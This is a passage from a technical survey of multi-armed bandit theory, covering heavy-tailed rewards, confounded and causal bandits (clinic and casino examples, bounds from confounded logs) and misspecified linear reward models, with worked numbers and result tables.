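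They compared AHB with UCB on ten arms over 100,000 rounds, multiplying all rewards by factors from 0.01 to 10. AHB's regret changed only in proportion to the rewards. When UCB assumed a scale that was far too large, it played almost at random. When the assumed scale was 100 times too small, UCB's regret was linear. When it was ten times too small, regret was linear for high-variance rewards, but the narrower bonus improved the results for low-variance rewards. AHB also beat UCB with the correct scale, but that version of UCB was a weak baseline because it used the wide bonus from 2002.

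### Unknown heavy tails, 2023 to 2026

The trade-off is harsher when the learner knows only that the variance is finite. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, proved that if either the moment limit $u$ or the order $\varepsilon$ is unknown, no policy can match the worst-case rate available when both are known. Their policy, AdaR-UCB, recovers nearly the same rates, including logarithmic regret, under an extra assumption about the best arm. For every $M\ge0$, that arm's rewards of size above $M$ must contribute zero or less to its mean, so discarding them never makes the arm look worse on average. Taking $M=0$ shows that the best mean cannot be positive, so the running example qualifies only after all rewards are shifted down, for instance by 1. *uniINF* (2024) develops a policy that does not require known tail parameters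 and also handles rewards chosen by an adversary.

Genalti and Metelli posed the best possible rates without extra assumptions as an open question in *Open Problem* (2025) and answered it in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026). For finite variance, a policy with worst-case rate $\Phi(T)$ must have regret of at least order $(T/\Phi(T))^2$ on fixed problems. The square arises because the guarantee now scales with the typical size of the rewards, which for a rare jackpot is about $2\Delta/\sqrt p$ instead of $2\Delta/p$. This smaller scale allows less regret from missing a jackpot, so the policy must look for much rarer ones. Since regret on a fixed problem cannot grow faster than the worst-case rate, $\Phi(T)$ must be at least of order $T^{2/3}$.

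A simple policy attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. It plays the arms in turn for slightly more than $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rounds, then commits to the arm with the highest median of means. In the running example with a million rounds, it explores for about 13,300 rounds, which adds about 660 to the regret. The same schedule works without knowing $\varepsilon$, but with additional regret when the tails are heavier. The table gives the power of $T$ in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithms, with this schedule in the last row.

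| Known in advance | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ and $u$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| $\varepsilon$ only | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| neither | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No policy that keeps the $T^{2/3}$ rate at $\varepsilon=1$ can improve the other entries in the last row. The exponent of $T$ approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, and Genalti and Metelli prove that no policy has sublinear regret uniformly over all $\varepsilon$. They leave open the question of what is the weakest extra assumption that restores the rates in the first row.

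## 2015 to 2026: hidden causes of both choice and reward

A confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the choice of an arm and the reward. Confounders make it hard to judge treatments from ordinary medical records, and removing their influence is a main purpose of randomised trials. UCB1 also avoids this problem when it picks every arm itself. But it can miss a better policy that uses people's inclinations, and it can fail badly if it starts from a log of other people's choices.

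### Observing and intervening

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, here called A and B. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. At one setting of the example's adjustable gap, patients recover on A if their age is below 0.4 and on B if it is below 0.3. The physicians give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else, but the clinic's log does not include age.

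| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate among patients whose physicians chose it | 0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery rate if every patient received it | 40% | 30% |

B looks better in the log only because the physicians gave A to patients who were too old to recover on either treatment.

The first row comes from observing and contains the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=a]$, where $X$ is the arm someone chose and $Y$ is the reward. The second row comes from intervening and contains the means $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=a)]$, where "do" indicates that the learner sets the arm regardless of what anyone would have chosen.

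Suppose UCB1 now assigns the treatments. Its choice depends only on earlier rewards and a tie-break, both unrelated to the next patient's age. The patients who receive A therefore have the same distribution of ages as those who receive B. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected reward of arm $a$ is always $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=a)]$, the fixed conditional mean that the 2002 proof requires. UCB1 does not have to choose at random, as a clinical trial does. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) makes the more general point that when an agent learns by interacting directly with its environment, the conditional probabilities it estimates are also causal.

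The argument assumes that the hidden factors in a new round are unrelated to those in earlier rounds, which is false when rewards depend on the day. It also assumes that each patient receives the treatment UCB1 picked.

### When people can decline the chosen arm

Suppose UCB1 can only recommend a treatment. Half the patients at every age follow the recommendation, and the physicians treat the other half by their usual rule. The learner can credit each recovery either to the treatment the patient received or to the one UCB1 recommended.

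The confounding returns if UCB1 credits each outcome to the treatment the patient received. If UCB1 always recommended A, the average recovery rate would be 33.3% for patients who received A and 37.5% for those who received B. If it always recommended B, the averages would be 0% and 33.3%. B has the higher average for any mixture of recommendations, so UCB1 settles on recommending B.

Crediting the reward to the recommendation correctly identifies A as better. Recommending A leads to recovery in 35% of patients, and recommending B in 30%. Both figures include the half of patients who ignore the advice and recover at a rate of 30% either way. The 2002 theorem applies to these two recommendations, with a gap of 0.05. A learner that settles on B loses 0.05 in expected reward every round.

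The recommendation is an instrumental variable, a factor that changes which treatment people receive but is unrelated to the hidden cause and has no other effect on the reward. Recommending A instead of B raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points and the share of patients who receive A by 50 percentage points. Dividing 5 percentage points by 0.5 gives 10 percentage points, the true advantage of A among patients who follow the advice.

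In *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, Li, Luo and Zhang (2021) studied a learner that uses recorded features to choose arms when those features are correlated with unrecorded influences on the reward. A biased estimate changes which arms the learner plays, and so which data it collects, so the bias can reinforce itself. They added instrumental variables to standard bandit policies, and the modified policies recovered the true parameters with regret close to logarithmic.

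### A casino that exploits its customers' inclinations

Removing the influence of people's inclinations also removes any information those inclinations contain. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. These factors determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play. The machines detect both factors and set their payout rates to exploit that inclination. The gambler doesn't know that either factor matters.

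| Gambler and lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays with probability | Machine 2 pays with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, not blinking | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each row occurs a quarter of the time. Gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability $(0.10+0.10+0.20+0.20)/4=0.15$. Gamblers who always play machine 1 win with probability $(0.10+0.50+0.40+0.20)/4=0.30$, and so do those who always play machine 2. Gamblers who always play against their inclination win with probability $(0.50+0.50+0.40+0.40)/4=0.45$.

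In the story, the law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors assign random players to random machines and measure exactly 30%, while ordinary customers win 15% of the time.

UCB1 does no better than the inspectors. Both of its arms have a mean of 0.30, so every sequence of choices has zero regret against the best fixed arm, and the 2002 theorem still holds. The simulations of Bareinboim and colleagues measure regret against a stronger comparison, the best machine for each combination of drunkenness and lights. UCB1 falls short of it by an average of 0.15 per round, so its regret grows without limit, as does that of the other standard policies they tested. More exploration would not help, because the two machines are equally good for a player who ignores which one they feel inclined to choose.

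### Using the inclination

Bareinboim and colleagues propose a different rule for choosing an arm. For a player inclined to play $x$, it selects the arm $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid X=x],$$

where $Y_a$ is the reward that arm $a$ would give in that round. They call this the regret decision criterion, because the player asks in advance whether they would regret following their inclination. "Regret" here has a different meaning from the cumulative loss $R_T$. In the casino, the quantity is 0.15 when $a=x$ and 0.45 when $a\ne x$, so the rule always goes against the inclination.

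With two arms, a player can work out the 0.45 before anyone has tried playing against their inclination. Half of all gamblers are inclined to play machine 1, and watching them shows that they win with probability 0.15. The inspectors' experiment shows that machine 1 pays 0.30 on average when the inspectors pick the players at random. If $v$ is the payout of machine 1 to gamblers who are inclined to play machine 2, then

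$$0.30=0.5\times0.15+0.5\times v,$$

so $v=0.45$. The observed and experimental averages together contain information that neither contains alone.

With three arms, this calculation no longer works because the equation for each arm has two unknowns. The player can instead stop just before acting, record the intended arm, and let the policy choose which arm to play. Repeating this gives an average reward for each pair of intended and played arms.

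The 2015 paper builds both ideas into a version of Thompson sampling. The modified policy keeps separate records for each inclination and starts with the payouts observed from ordinary gamblers, so it mainly has to learn what happens when players go against their inclination. In each round, it draws a mean for each machine and multiplies the draw for the one that currently looks worse by $1-|Q_1-Q_2|$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the estimated payouts for going against and following the inclination. In the casino, this factor settles near $1-0.30=0.70$. It speeds up learning when the early estimates are right, but it also reduces exploration of a machine that has been unlucky. Bareinboim and colleagues support it with simulations, not a regret bound.

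They tested it on the casino and on a second problem in which machine 1 looks better in observations of gamblers, but machine 2 is better in an experiment. The first table gives each simple rule's probability of winning, calculated from the payout tables.

| Rule | Casino | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always machine 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Always machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Follow the inclination | 0.15 | 0.275 |
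| Go against the inclination | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second table gives the average regret after 1,000 rounds, from 1,000 runs, measured against the best machine in each situation.

| Policy | Casino | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling with the inclination as a context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Modified Thompson sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

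In the casino, ordinary Thompson sampling's regret is almost exactly what always playing any one arm would lose, $0.15\times1{,}000=150$. In the second problem, always playing machine 2 would lose 75, so only about 9 of the 84 comes from learning which machine is better. Recording the inclination removes most of the regret in both problems, and the modified policy's further improvement is much smaller.

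*Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) extended this approach to combine observational and experimental data. The equation for machine 1 shows why combining them can also help with more arms. If there are three possible inclinations and the learner knows an arm's overall experimental average and its payout for two of them, it can calculate the third payout without further experiments.

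### Is the inclination simply a context?

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice and may play different arms depending on it. In the reviews NIPS published of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer argued that if the learner can measure the inclination before each play, the casino is "just" a contextual bandit. Another suggested replacing the two machines with two new arms, "follow" the inclination and "go against" it.

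With that replacement, UCB1 achieves logarithmic regret in the casino. The new arms have means of 0.15 and 0.45, so the 2002 theorem bounds the regret by about $27\ln T+1.3$. The replacement would not work on every problem, because the best rule may be to follow one inclination and go against another.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's more general method runs a separate copy of UCB for each inclination. Within each copy, both machines have fixed means, so the 2002 theorem applies again. For the casino, the two bounds add up to about $53\ln T+2.6$, which is 494 after 10,000 rounds. Playing any fixed arm would lose 1,500 by then.

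The reply to the 2015 paper's reviews acknowledged that contextual bandit policies can solve the problem by treating the intention as a context. It described the paper's contribution as distinguishing the intended action from the executed one, and using that distinction to start a policy from observational data. The 2026 introduction adds that an intention differs from an ordinary context because it would have determined the action if the learner had not intervened. This difference matters for interpreting old data, but once the learner has recorded the intention and chooses the arm itself, the regret analysis is the same as for any other context.

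The first reviewer also questioned the simulations, because the modified policy received the observational data and the contextual version did not. The modified policy also used the extra weighting. Its advantage of about 10 in both problems therefore doesn't show that the causal criterion is better than treating the inclination as a context. The comparison with ordinary Thompson sampling is still good evidence for recording the inclination.

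Recording people's inclinations is not always worthwhile. Suppose that in the running example, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the inclinations have nothing to do with the rewards. Two copies of UCB1, one for each inclination, must then learn the same thing, so the leading term of the bound rises from $80\ln T$ to $160\ln T$. An inclination is useful when it reflects something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks, which may influence the prescription a doctor intends to give.

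Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that uses the player's inclination is never worse than the best fixed arm. They also state that there is a problem where every policy that ignores the inclination earns at least 0.5 less per round than the best policy that uses it. They cite the casino as an example, but the loss there is 0.15. The loss does reach 0.5 in a simpler problem, where a hidden fair coin decides which of two machines the player is inclined to play, and only the other machine pays. Playing the same machine every round then pays half the time, while going against the inclination always pays.

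Using inclinations also requires a person to form an intention in each round, so the system is not fully automatic. The 2026 introduction therefore considers policies that can ask for the person's intention in only a limited share of rounds. If a casino player could use their inclination in 10% of rounds and had to play a fixed machine in the rest, they would win with probability $0.9\times0.30+0.1\times0.45=0.315$.

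### Which variables to set

A learner often controls several variables and could leave some of them alone. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, show that setting all of them can rule out the best policy. In their example, a hidden fair coin $U$ is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the variable $X$ differs from $U$ and 0 otherwise. $X$ equals $1-U$ when the learner leaves it alone, so the reward is always 1, whereas setting $X$ to 0 or 1 earns 1/2 on average.

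Without intervention, $X$ always differs from $U$ and the reward is always 1. If the learner sets $X$ to either value, the reward is 1 only half the time. A UCB1 learner whose two arms are "set $X$ to 0" and "set $X$ to 1" therefore has zero regret relative to those arms, but loses an average of 0.5 per round compared with not intervening. The hidden information leads to good natural choices here, but to bad ones in the casino.

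Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee give an example in which the best policy sets one variable and leaves another alone. $X_1$ influences $X_2$, and $X_2$ influences the reward. A hidden fair coin $U_2$ affects both $X_2$ and the reward:

$$X_2=X_1\oplus U_2,\qquad Y=X_2\oplus U_2,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. If the learner sets only $X_1=1$, the two effects of $U_2$ cancel and the reward is always 1. If it also sets $X_2$, they no longer cancel, and the mean reward is 0.5 whatever values it picks. A hospital might face something similar if it sets a target for a patient's blood pressure and leaves the dose to nurses who can see how the patient is doing. Fixing the dose as well would discard what the nurses see.

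The simplest remedy is to treat every combination of interventions as an arm, including doing nothing. The 2002 theorem then bounds regret against the best of these arms. But with $k$ variables that each take two values, there are $3^k$ arms, because the learner can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. Ten variables give 59,049 arms, compared with 1,024 if the learner always sets all ten.

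Lee and Bareinboim shorten the list by assuming that the learner knows the causal graph. This is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others and which pairs share a hidden cause. The learner does not need to know how strong the influences are. If the reward shares no hidden cause with anything that influences it, setting all of its direct causes is enough. Otherwise, Lee and Bareinboim find the candidate sets as follows:

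1. Leave out variables that have no influence on the reward, and start a group that contains only the reward.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and every variable that a member influences. Repeat until the group stops growing.
3. Take the variables outside the group that directly influence a member. These form one candidate set.
4. Repeat the procedure on the graphs that result from setting other variables, since setting a variable cuts its links to its own causes.

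In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the group starts with the reward and adds $X_2$, because they share $U_2$. $X_1$ is the only outside influence on the group, so setting $X_1$ alone is a candidate. If the learner sets $X_2$, the hidden link between $X_2$ and the reward disappears, so setting $X_2$ alone is the second candidate. Doing nothing cannot beat the best value of $X_1$, and setting both variables has the same effect as setting $X_2$ alone, so only four of the nine arms remain.

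The graph alone does not determine which of the two candidates is better. If the reward were $X_2+U_2$ instead, setting $X_2=1$ would give 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for any setting of $X_1$. Lee and Bareinboim prove that their procedure finds exactly the sets that could be best under the given graph.

They tested it with Thompson sampling and KL-UCB over 300 runs. One problem had the same graph as this example, and another had a larger graph with more hidden causes. The table gives the Thompson sampling results. The last column is the share of runs that ended with the policy playing a best arm.

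| Problem | Which arms the policy could play | Number of arms | Regret | Playing a best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, 1,000 rounds | candidate sets only | 4 | 16 | 99% |
| | every combination | 9 | 43 | 93% |
| | all variables set at once | 4 | 272 | 0% |
| Larger graph, 10,000 rounds | candidate sets only | 16 | 91 | 99% |
| | every combination | 243 | 1,469 | 85% |
| | all variables set at once | 32 | 2,785 | 0% |

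Setting every variable at once performed worst in both problems because the best option was not among its arms. On a third problem, without hidden common causes, it found a best arm, and its KL-UCB regret after 1,000 rounds was 12, compared with 3 for the candidate sets and 72 for every combination. These results assume a correct graph. If the graph wrongly omitted the hidden cause shared by $X_2$ and the reward, the learner would set only $X_2$ and never find the best policy in the original example.

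### Starting UCB1 from a confounded log

Learners often have a log from before the bandit policy started, which could save many rounds of exploration. The obvious method, direct transfer, counts logged rewards as if UCB1 had collected them, and it works well when there is no confounding. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee tested direct transfer on a log from the clinic's physicians.

Suppose the log has 5,000 patients. About 1,000 received A, and none recovered. About 4,000 received B, and 37.5% recovered. After $t$ further rounds, A's index is at most

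$$0+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{1{,}000}}$$

until the policy tries it. As the policy keeps playing B, that treatment's average falls from 0.375 to its true mean of 0.30. A's index has to reach about 0.30 before the policy plays it, and this requires $\ln t$ to be about 45, or roughly $3.5\times10^{19}$ rounds. At round 10,000, A's index is still only 0.14. The policy therefore gives every patient the worse treatment and loses 0.1 per round. Plain UCB1, with no log at all, would try both treatments in its first two rounds.

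A larger log makes this worse. The next table shows roughly when direct transfer first tries A, assuming all averages equal their expected values.

| Patients in the log | Logged plays of A | First new play of A |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | round 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | round 38,000 |
| 2,000 | 400 | round 70 million |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | round $3.5\times10^{19}$ |

In general, suppose the log contains $m$ plays of the best arm and its logged average is lower than the inferior arm's true mean by $d$. UCB1 then won't choose the best arm until about round $e^{md^2/2}$. The exploration bonus accounts for random error, which shrinks as the log grows, but the bias from confounding does not shrink. The early zeros in Mendelson and Tadmor's example had a similar effect on UCB1, although there the arm itself had changed.

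No analysis of the logged treatments and recoveries can detect this problem. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee construct a second clinic that produces exactly the same log, but in which age has no effect, A never works and B works for 37.5% of patients. Telling the two clinics apart requires either a record of the missing factor or new trials. A few trials are often enough. In the first clinic, if the learner gives A to ten new patients of random ages, the chance that none recovers is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, and a single recovery would show that A's true recovery rate is above the logged rate of zero. Direct transfer fails because it never runs those trials.

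### Bounds that hold despite confounding

A confounded log still limits what an arm's true mean can be. In the clinic, 30% of all logged patients received B and recovered, and 50% received B and did not. The remaining 20% received A, and the log does not show what would have happened to them on B. Anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered, so B's true recovery rate is between 30% and 50%. By the same reasoning, A's rate is between 0% and 80%.

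For rewards between 0 and 1, the limits for arm $a$ are

$$l_a=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=a]\,P(X=a),\qquad r_a=l_a+1-P(X=a).$$

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee attribute these "natural bounds" to Manski's 1990 work and note that they cannot be narrowed without more assumptions or data. The bounds hold however the physicians chose, as long as the logged and new patients come from the same population.

Their clipped policy computes the usual UCB1 index from new rewards only. If the index is above $r_a$, the policy lowers it to $r_a$, and if it is below $l_a$, the policy raises it to $l_a$. They prove that its regret is at most

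$$8\sum_{\substack{a:\,\Delta_a>0\\ r_a\ge\mu^*}}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a\Delta_a.$$

This is the 2002 bound, except that an inferior arm contributes to the logarithmic part only if its upper limit is at least the best mean $\mu^*$. If the limit is lower, the arm's clipped index stays below $\mu^*$, so the policy plays the arm only when the best arm's index is also below $\mu^*$. The 2002 proof shows that the expected number of such rounds is bounded. If the logged data put every inferior arm's upper limit below $\mu^*$, regret is bounded by a constant.

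Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee compared the three policies on the clinic, using 5,000 logged patients and up to 10,000 new rounds. They tested gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 by changing B's recovery rate and keeping A's at 40%.

| Gap | Upper limit for B | Clipped UCB | Plain UCB | Direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, above A's mean of 0.4 | same as plain UCB | logarithmic bound of $80\ln T+0.4$ | highest regret |
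| 0.3 | 0.3, below A's mean of 0.4 | found A almost immediately; bound of 1.3 | logarithmic bound of $27\ln T+1.3$ | highest regret |

With the larger gap, B cannot be the better treatment, even though the recovery rates in the log are 12.5% for B and 0% for A. So many patients failed on B that it would not be better even if everyone else would have recovered on it. With the smaller gap, no treatment can be ruled out from the log, and clipping neither helps nor hurts.

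For rewards of 0 and 1, the upper limit $r_a$ equals 1 minus the share of all log entries that are failures of arm $a$. The log therefore excludes an inferior arm, and clipping can help, only if that arm's failures make up more than $1-\mu^*$ of all entries. In the clinic, this threshold is 60%. Failures of B make up 50% of the log at a gap of 0.1, and 70% at a gap of 0.3.

In the running example, the best arm succeeds 90% of the time, so the threshold is only 10%. Without confounding, an arm with a success probability of 0.8 passes this test once it makes up more than half of the log. If it makes up 60%, its upper limit is $0.6\times0.8+0.4=0.88$, and clipped UCB has bounded regret. The test is nearly useless for advertisements. If the best advertisement has a click rate of 1%, more than 99% of the log would have to be showings of one inferior advertisement that got no click. At most one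 advertisement can meet that condition, and the log would then contain almost no information about the others.

The theorem assumes $l_a$ and $r_a$ are known exactly, but in practice the learner estimates them. If the estimated upper limit for the best arm is slightly too low, clipping can permanently hold that arm's index below the mean of a close competitor. Widening the limits by a Hoeffding margin makes this unlikely. With 5,000 entries and an error probability of one in a million for each limit, the margin is about 0.037. The widened limits still exclude B at a gap of 0.3, where B's upper limit would rise from 0.30 to 0.34.

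Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee extend clipping to problems in which the learner takes several actions in sequence, such as a first treatment and then a follow-up. The leading term of their regret bound depends on the smallest gap among policies that the logged data cannot exclude. This term is therefore never larger than it would be without the logged data, and it is smaller when the data exclude the suboptimal policies with the smallest gaps.

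### Logs that record only part of the context

With stronger assumptions, a learner can get more information from a confounded log. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) considers linear contextual bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. The log is large and comes from a fixed policy, but it records only some of the features.

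Suppose a treatment's expected reward is $\theta_1z_1+\theta_2z_2$, where the log records the feature $z_1$ but not $z_2$. Fitting the logged rewards to $z_1$ alone gives $\theta_1+c\,\theta_2$ rather than $\theta_1$, where $c$ measures how $z_2$ varies with $z_1$ among the patients who received the treatment. Treating this number as $\theta_1$ would introduce the same kind of bias as direct transfer. But if the learner can find out $c$, the log gives one equation for the two unknown weights, so the learner needs new trials to determine only one more number.

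Tennenholtz and colleagues show that learning with such a log is closely related to a bandit problem with side information of this kind. They construct a policy that uses this information and prove regret bounds that improve on earlier ones by a factor related to the number of features visible in the log. They illustrate the method on artificial data. Unlike clipping, the policy can gain from a log that excludes no arm, but the gain depends on the linear model being correct.

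## 2017 to 2026: wrong reward formulas and rewards that measure the wrong thing

UCB1 estimates each arm's value only from that arm's recorded rewards. It uses no formula relating one arm to another, so it can't go wrong by using an incorrect one. It does assume that the recorded rewards are the ones the arms produced, and altering a small number of them can make its regret linear. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the rewards measure the quantity the learner is meant to maximize. If they don't, regret measured in recorded rewards can grow logarithmically while the loss in that quantity grows linearly.

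### What a formula linking the arms can cost

A site with 10,000 articles can't show every article hundreds of times to learn its click rate. A linear bandit describes each arm by $d$ known numbers, called features, and assumes the arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of them. Every play then gives information about the shared weights, and so about every arm. LinUCB, also called OFUL, estimates the weights by least squares and plays the arm with the highest optimistic prediction. If the formula is correct, LinUCB's regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, however many arms there are.

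Suppose two arms have features 1 and 2, and the model assumes that mean reward equals $\theta$ times the feature. The true means are 0.5 and 0.4, so no $\theta$ fits both. For any positive $\theta$, the model predicts twice as much reward for arm 2 as for arm 1, although arm 1 is better. With rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate of $\theta$ is never negative, and the exploration bonus does not change the ranking. LinUCB therefore plays arm 2 in every round, and its regret is exactly $0.1T$.

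After many plays of arm 2, the estimate settles at $\theta=0.2$ and correctly predicts a reward of 0.4 from that arm, so the learner sees no sign that its reward formula is wrong. Forcing some plays of arm 1 doesn't help, because its higher rewards push $\theta$ up towards 0.5, which makes arm 2 look even better.

UCB1 ignores the features and in effect gives each arm its own weight, so it can fit any set of means. The gap is 0.1, so the 2002 theorem bounds its regret by $80\ln T+0.43$, or 1,106 at a million rounds, compared with 100,000 for LinUCB.

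### Linear regret from one wrong arm

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that this weakness extends beyond LinUCB. Any policy whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ on every problem where the linear formula holds has linear regret on some problem where the formula is wrong for only one arm.

The proof starts with a linear problem that has about $\sqrt T$ inferior arms. Suppose the best mean is 0.5 and the others are near 0.1. The policy can afford only about $d\sqrt T$ inferior plays in total, so at least one inferior arm gets an average of only about $d$ plays, a number that does not grow with $T$. Now raise that arm's mean to 0.9. So few plays give little evidence of the change, and with some fixed probability the policy carries on as before, losing at least 0.4 in almost every round. (The printed proof treats all gaps as close to 1, which is impossible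 in both problems when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the argument works with these smaller gaps.)

The policy neglects the raised arm because the formula makes trying it seem unnecessary. UCB1 would have to try every arm, but with about $\sqrt T$ arms its worst-case regret is still sublinear, of order $T^{3/4}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed testing the formula first. Their policy plays $d+1$ arms equally often, fits the weights to the first $d$ and predicts the reward of the last. If the prediction matches the observed average within the margins of error, the policy continues with OFUL. Otherwise it switches to UCB. In the two-arm example, the fit to arm 1 predicts a reward of 1.0 from arm 2, which gives 0.4, and a few hundred plays of each arm would reveal the difference. The test works when the formula is wrong for most arms, but it can easily miss a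 single arm that breaks the formula among thousands that fit it.

They tried the policy on Yahoo search data, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. The average rating was 1.13, and the best linear fit missed the mean ratings by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67. The policy correctly switched to UCB when it played each tested arm 70 times, but the test took 3,570 rounds. When it played each tested arm ten times, it kept the linear model and had high regret.

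### Regret proportional to the size of the error

A nearly correct formula can still be useful. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, assume that some linear formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean for every arm. For a policy that eliminates arms in phases, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{dT\ln(KT)}+\varepsilon T\sqrt d\,\ln T.$$

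The first term is the usual regret from learning the weights. The second grows linearly because the policy may settle on an arm that is best only under the formula.

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from extrapolation. The policy tests at most about $4d\ln\ln d+16$ well-chosen arms and uses the fitted weights to predict the rest. Errors of size $\varepsilon$ in the tested arms can combine into an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ elsewhere. With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, testing about 49 arms is enough, however many arms there are. But even without noise, the arm that looks best can be worse than the true best arm by up to 0.11, eleven times the error in the formula.

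Avoiding this loss can require trying nearly every arm. Suppose one arm out of a million always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. With about 11,000 features, the construction by Lattimore and colleagues makes the arms' feature vectors so close to perpendicular that, whichever arm gives the 1, some linear formula is within 0.1 of every reward. The learner still has to find that arm, which takes about 500,000 plays on average, the same as with no features.

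A slightly wrong formula may be a better choice than UCB1 over a realistic horizon. With 10,000 arms, ten features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms add up to about 4,200 at 100,000 rounds, compared with about 32,000 for UCB1's $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. UCB1 has the better guarantee only after about $K/(\varepsilon^2d)$ rounds, which is ten million here.

The policy of Lattimore and colleagues does not need to know $\varepsilon$, but it incurs the extra loss. A learner who wants to identify the best arms more precisely needs an upper bound on the error. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that without that bound, a learner who knows the formula is wrong is effectively no better off than one with no formula.

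The linear term disappears if the error shrinks fast enough as the horizon grows. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) simplifies a problem with changing sets of arms, which introduces an error of order $T^{-c}$ per round, where $c > 1$. Over $T$ rounds these errors add up to order $T^{1-c}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

### Why the ranking matters more than the error

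Bounds in terms of $\varepsilon$ describe the worst problem with an error of that size. On a particular problem, regret depends on whether the fitted formula ranks the best arm first. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with features 3 and 1 and true means 20 and 18. The best formula is wrong by 8.5, over four times the gap between the means, but every positive $\theta$ correctly ranks the first arm higher.

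The table compares three such problems. The error is the larger of the two arms' errors, at the $\theta$ that minimizes it. The range of $\theta$ covers every possible mix of plays, ignoring noise.

| Features | True means | Error | Range of fitted $\theta$ | Arm that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 to 0.5 | arm 2, which is worse |
| 10 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.4 | arm 1, which is better |
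| 1 and 2 | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.2 to 0.1 | depends on the plays so far |

The second problem has the same means as the first and a larger error, but LinUCB plays the better arm in every round. In the third, one fit that ranks the arms correctly is not enough, because the fit depends on which arm the learner has played most. A learner that has mostly played arm 1 estimates a negative $\theta$, which makes arm 1 look better, while a learner that has mostly played arm 2 correctly prefers arm 2. Ghosh and colleagues used a problem of this type to show that once OFUL has played the worse arm almost exclusively for long enough, it is likely to continue.

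Banerjee and Gopalan therefore require the formula to rank the best arm first for every possible mix of plays. With $d$ features, checking the formulas that exactly fit $d$ arms at a time is enough, because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these. If the ranking also survives small changes in the means, then whatever the size of the error, LinUCB has regret of order $d\sqrt T$, and ε-greedy has regret of order $\sqrt T$ when it explores with probability $1/\sqrt t$. The learner cannot check the condition in advance, because it depends on the true means.

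Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, use a condition on the error that protects the ranking. Writing $f(a)$ for the formula's prediction for arm $a$, they require

$$|f(a)-\mu_a|\le\rho\,\Delta_a$$

for some $\rho$ below 1. The formula must be exact for the best arm but can be far off for bad ones. With $\rho=0.3$, it may be wrong by 0.24 for an arm with a gap of 0.8, but only by 0.003 for an arm with a gap of 0.01. No inferior arm's predicted reward can reach $\mu^*$, so the best arm stays first.

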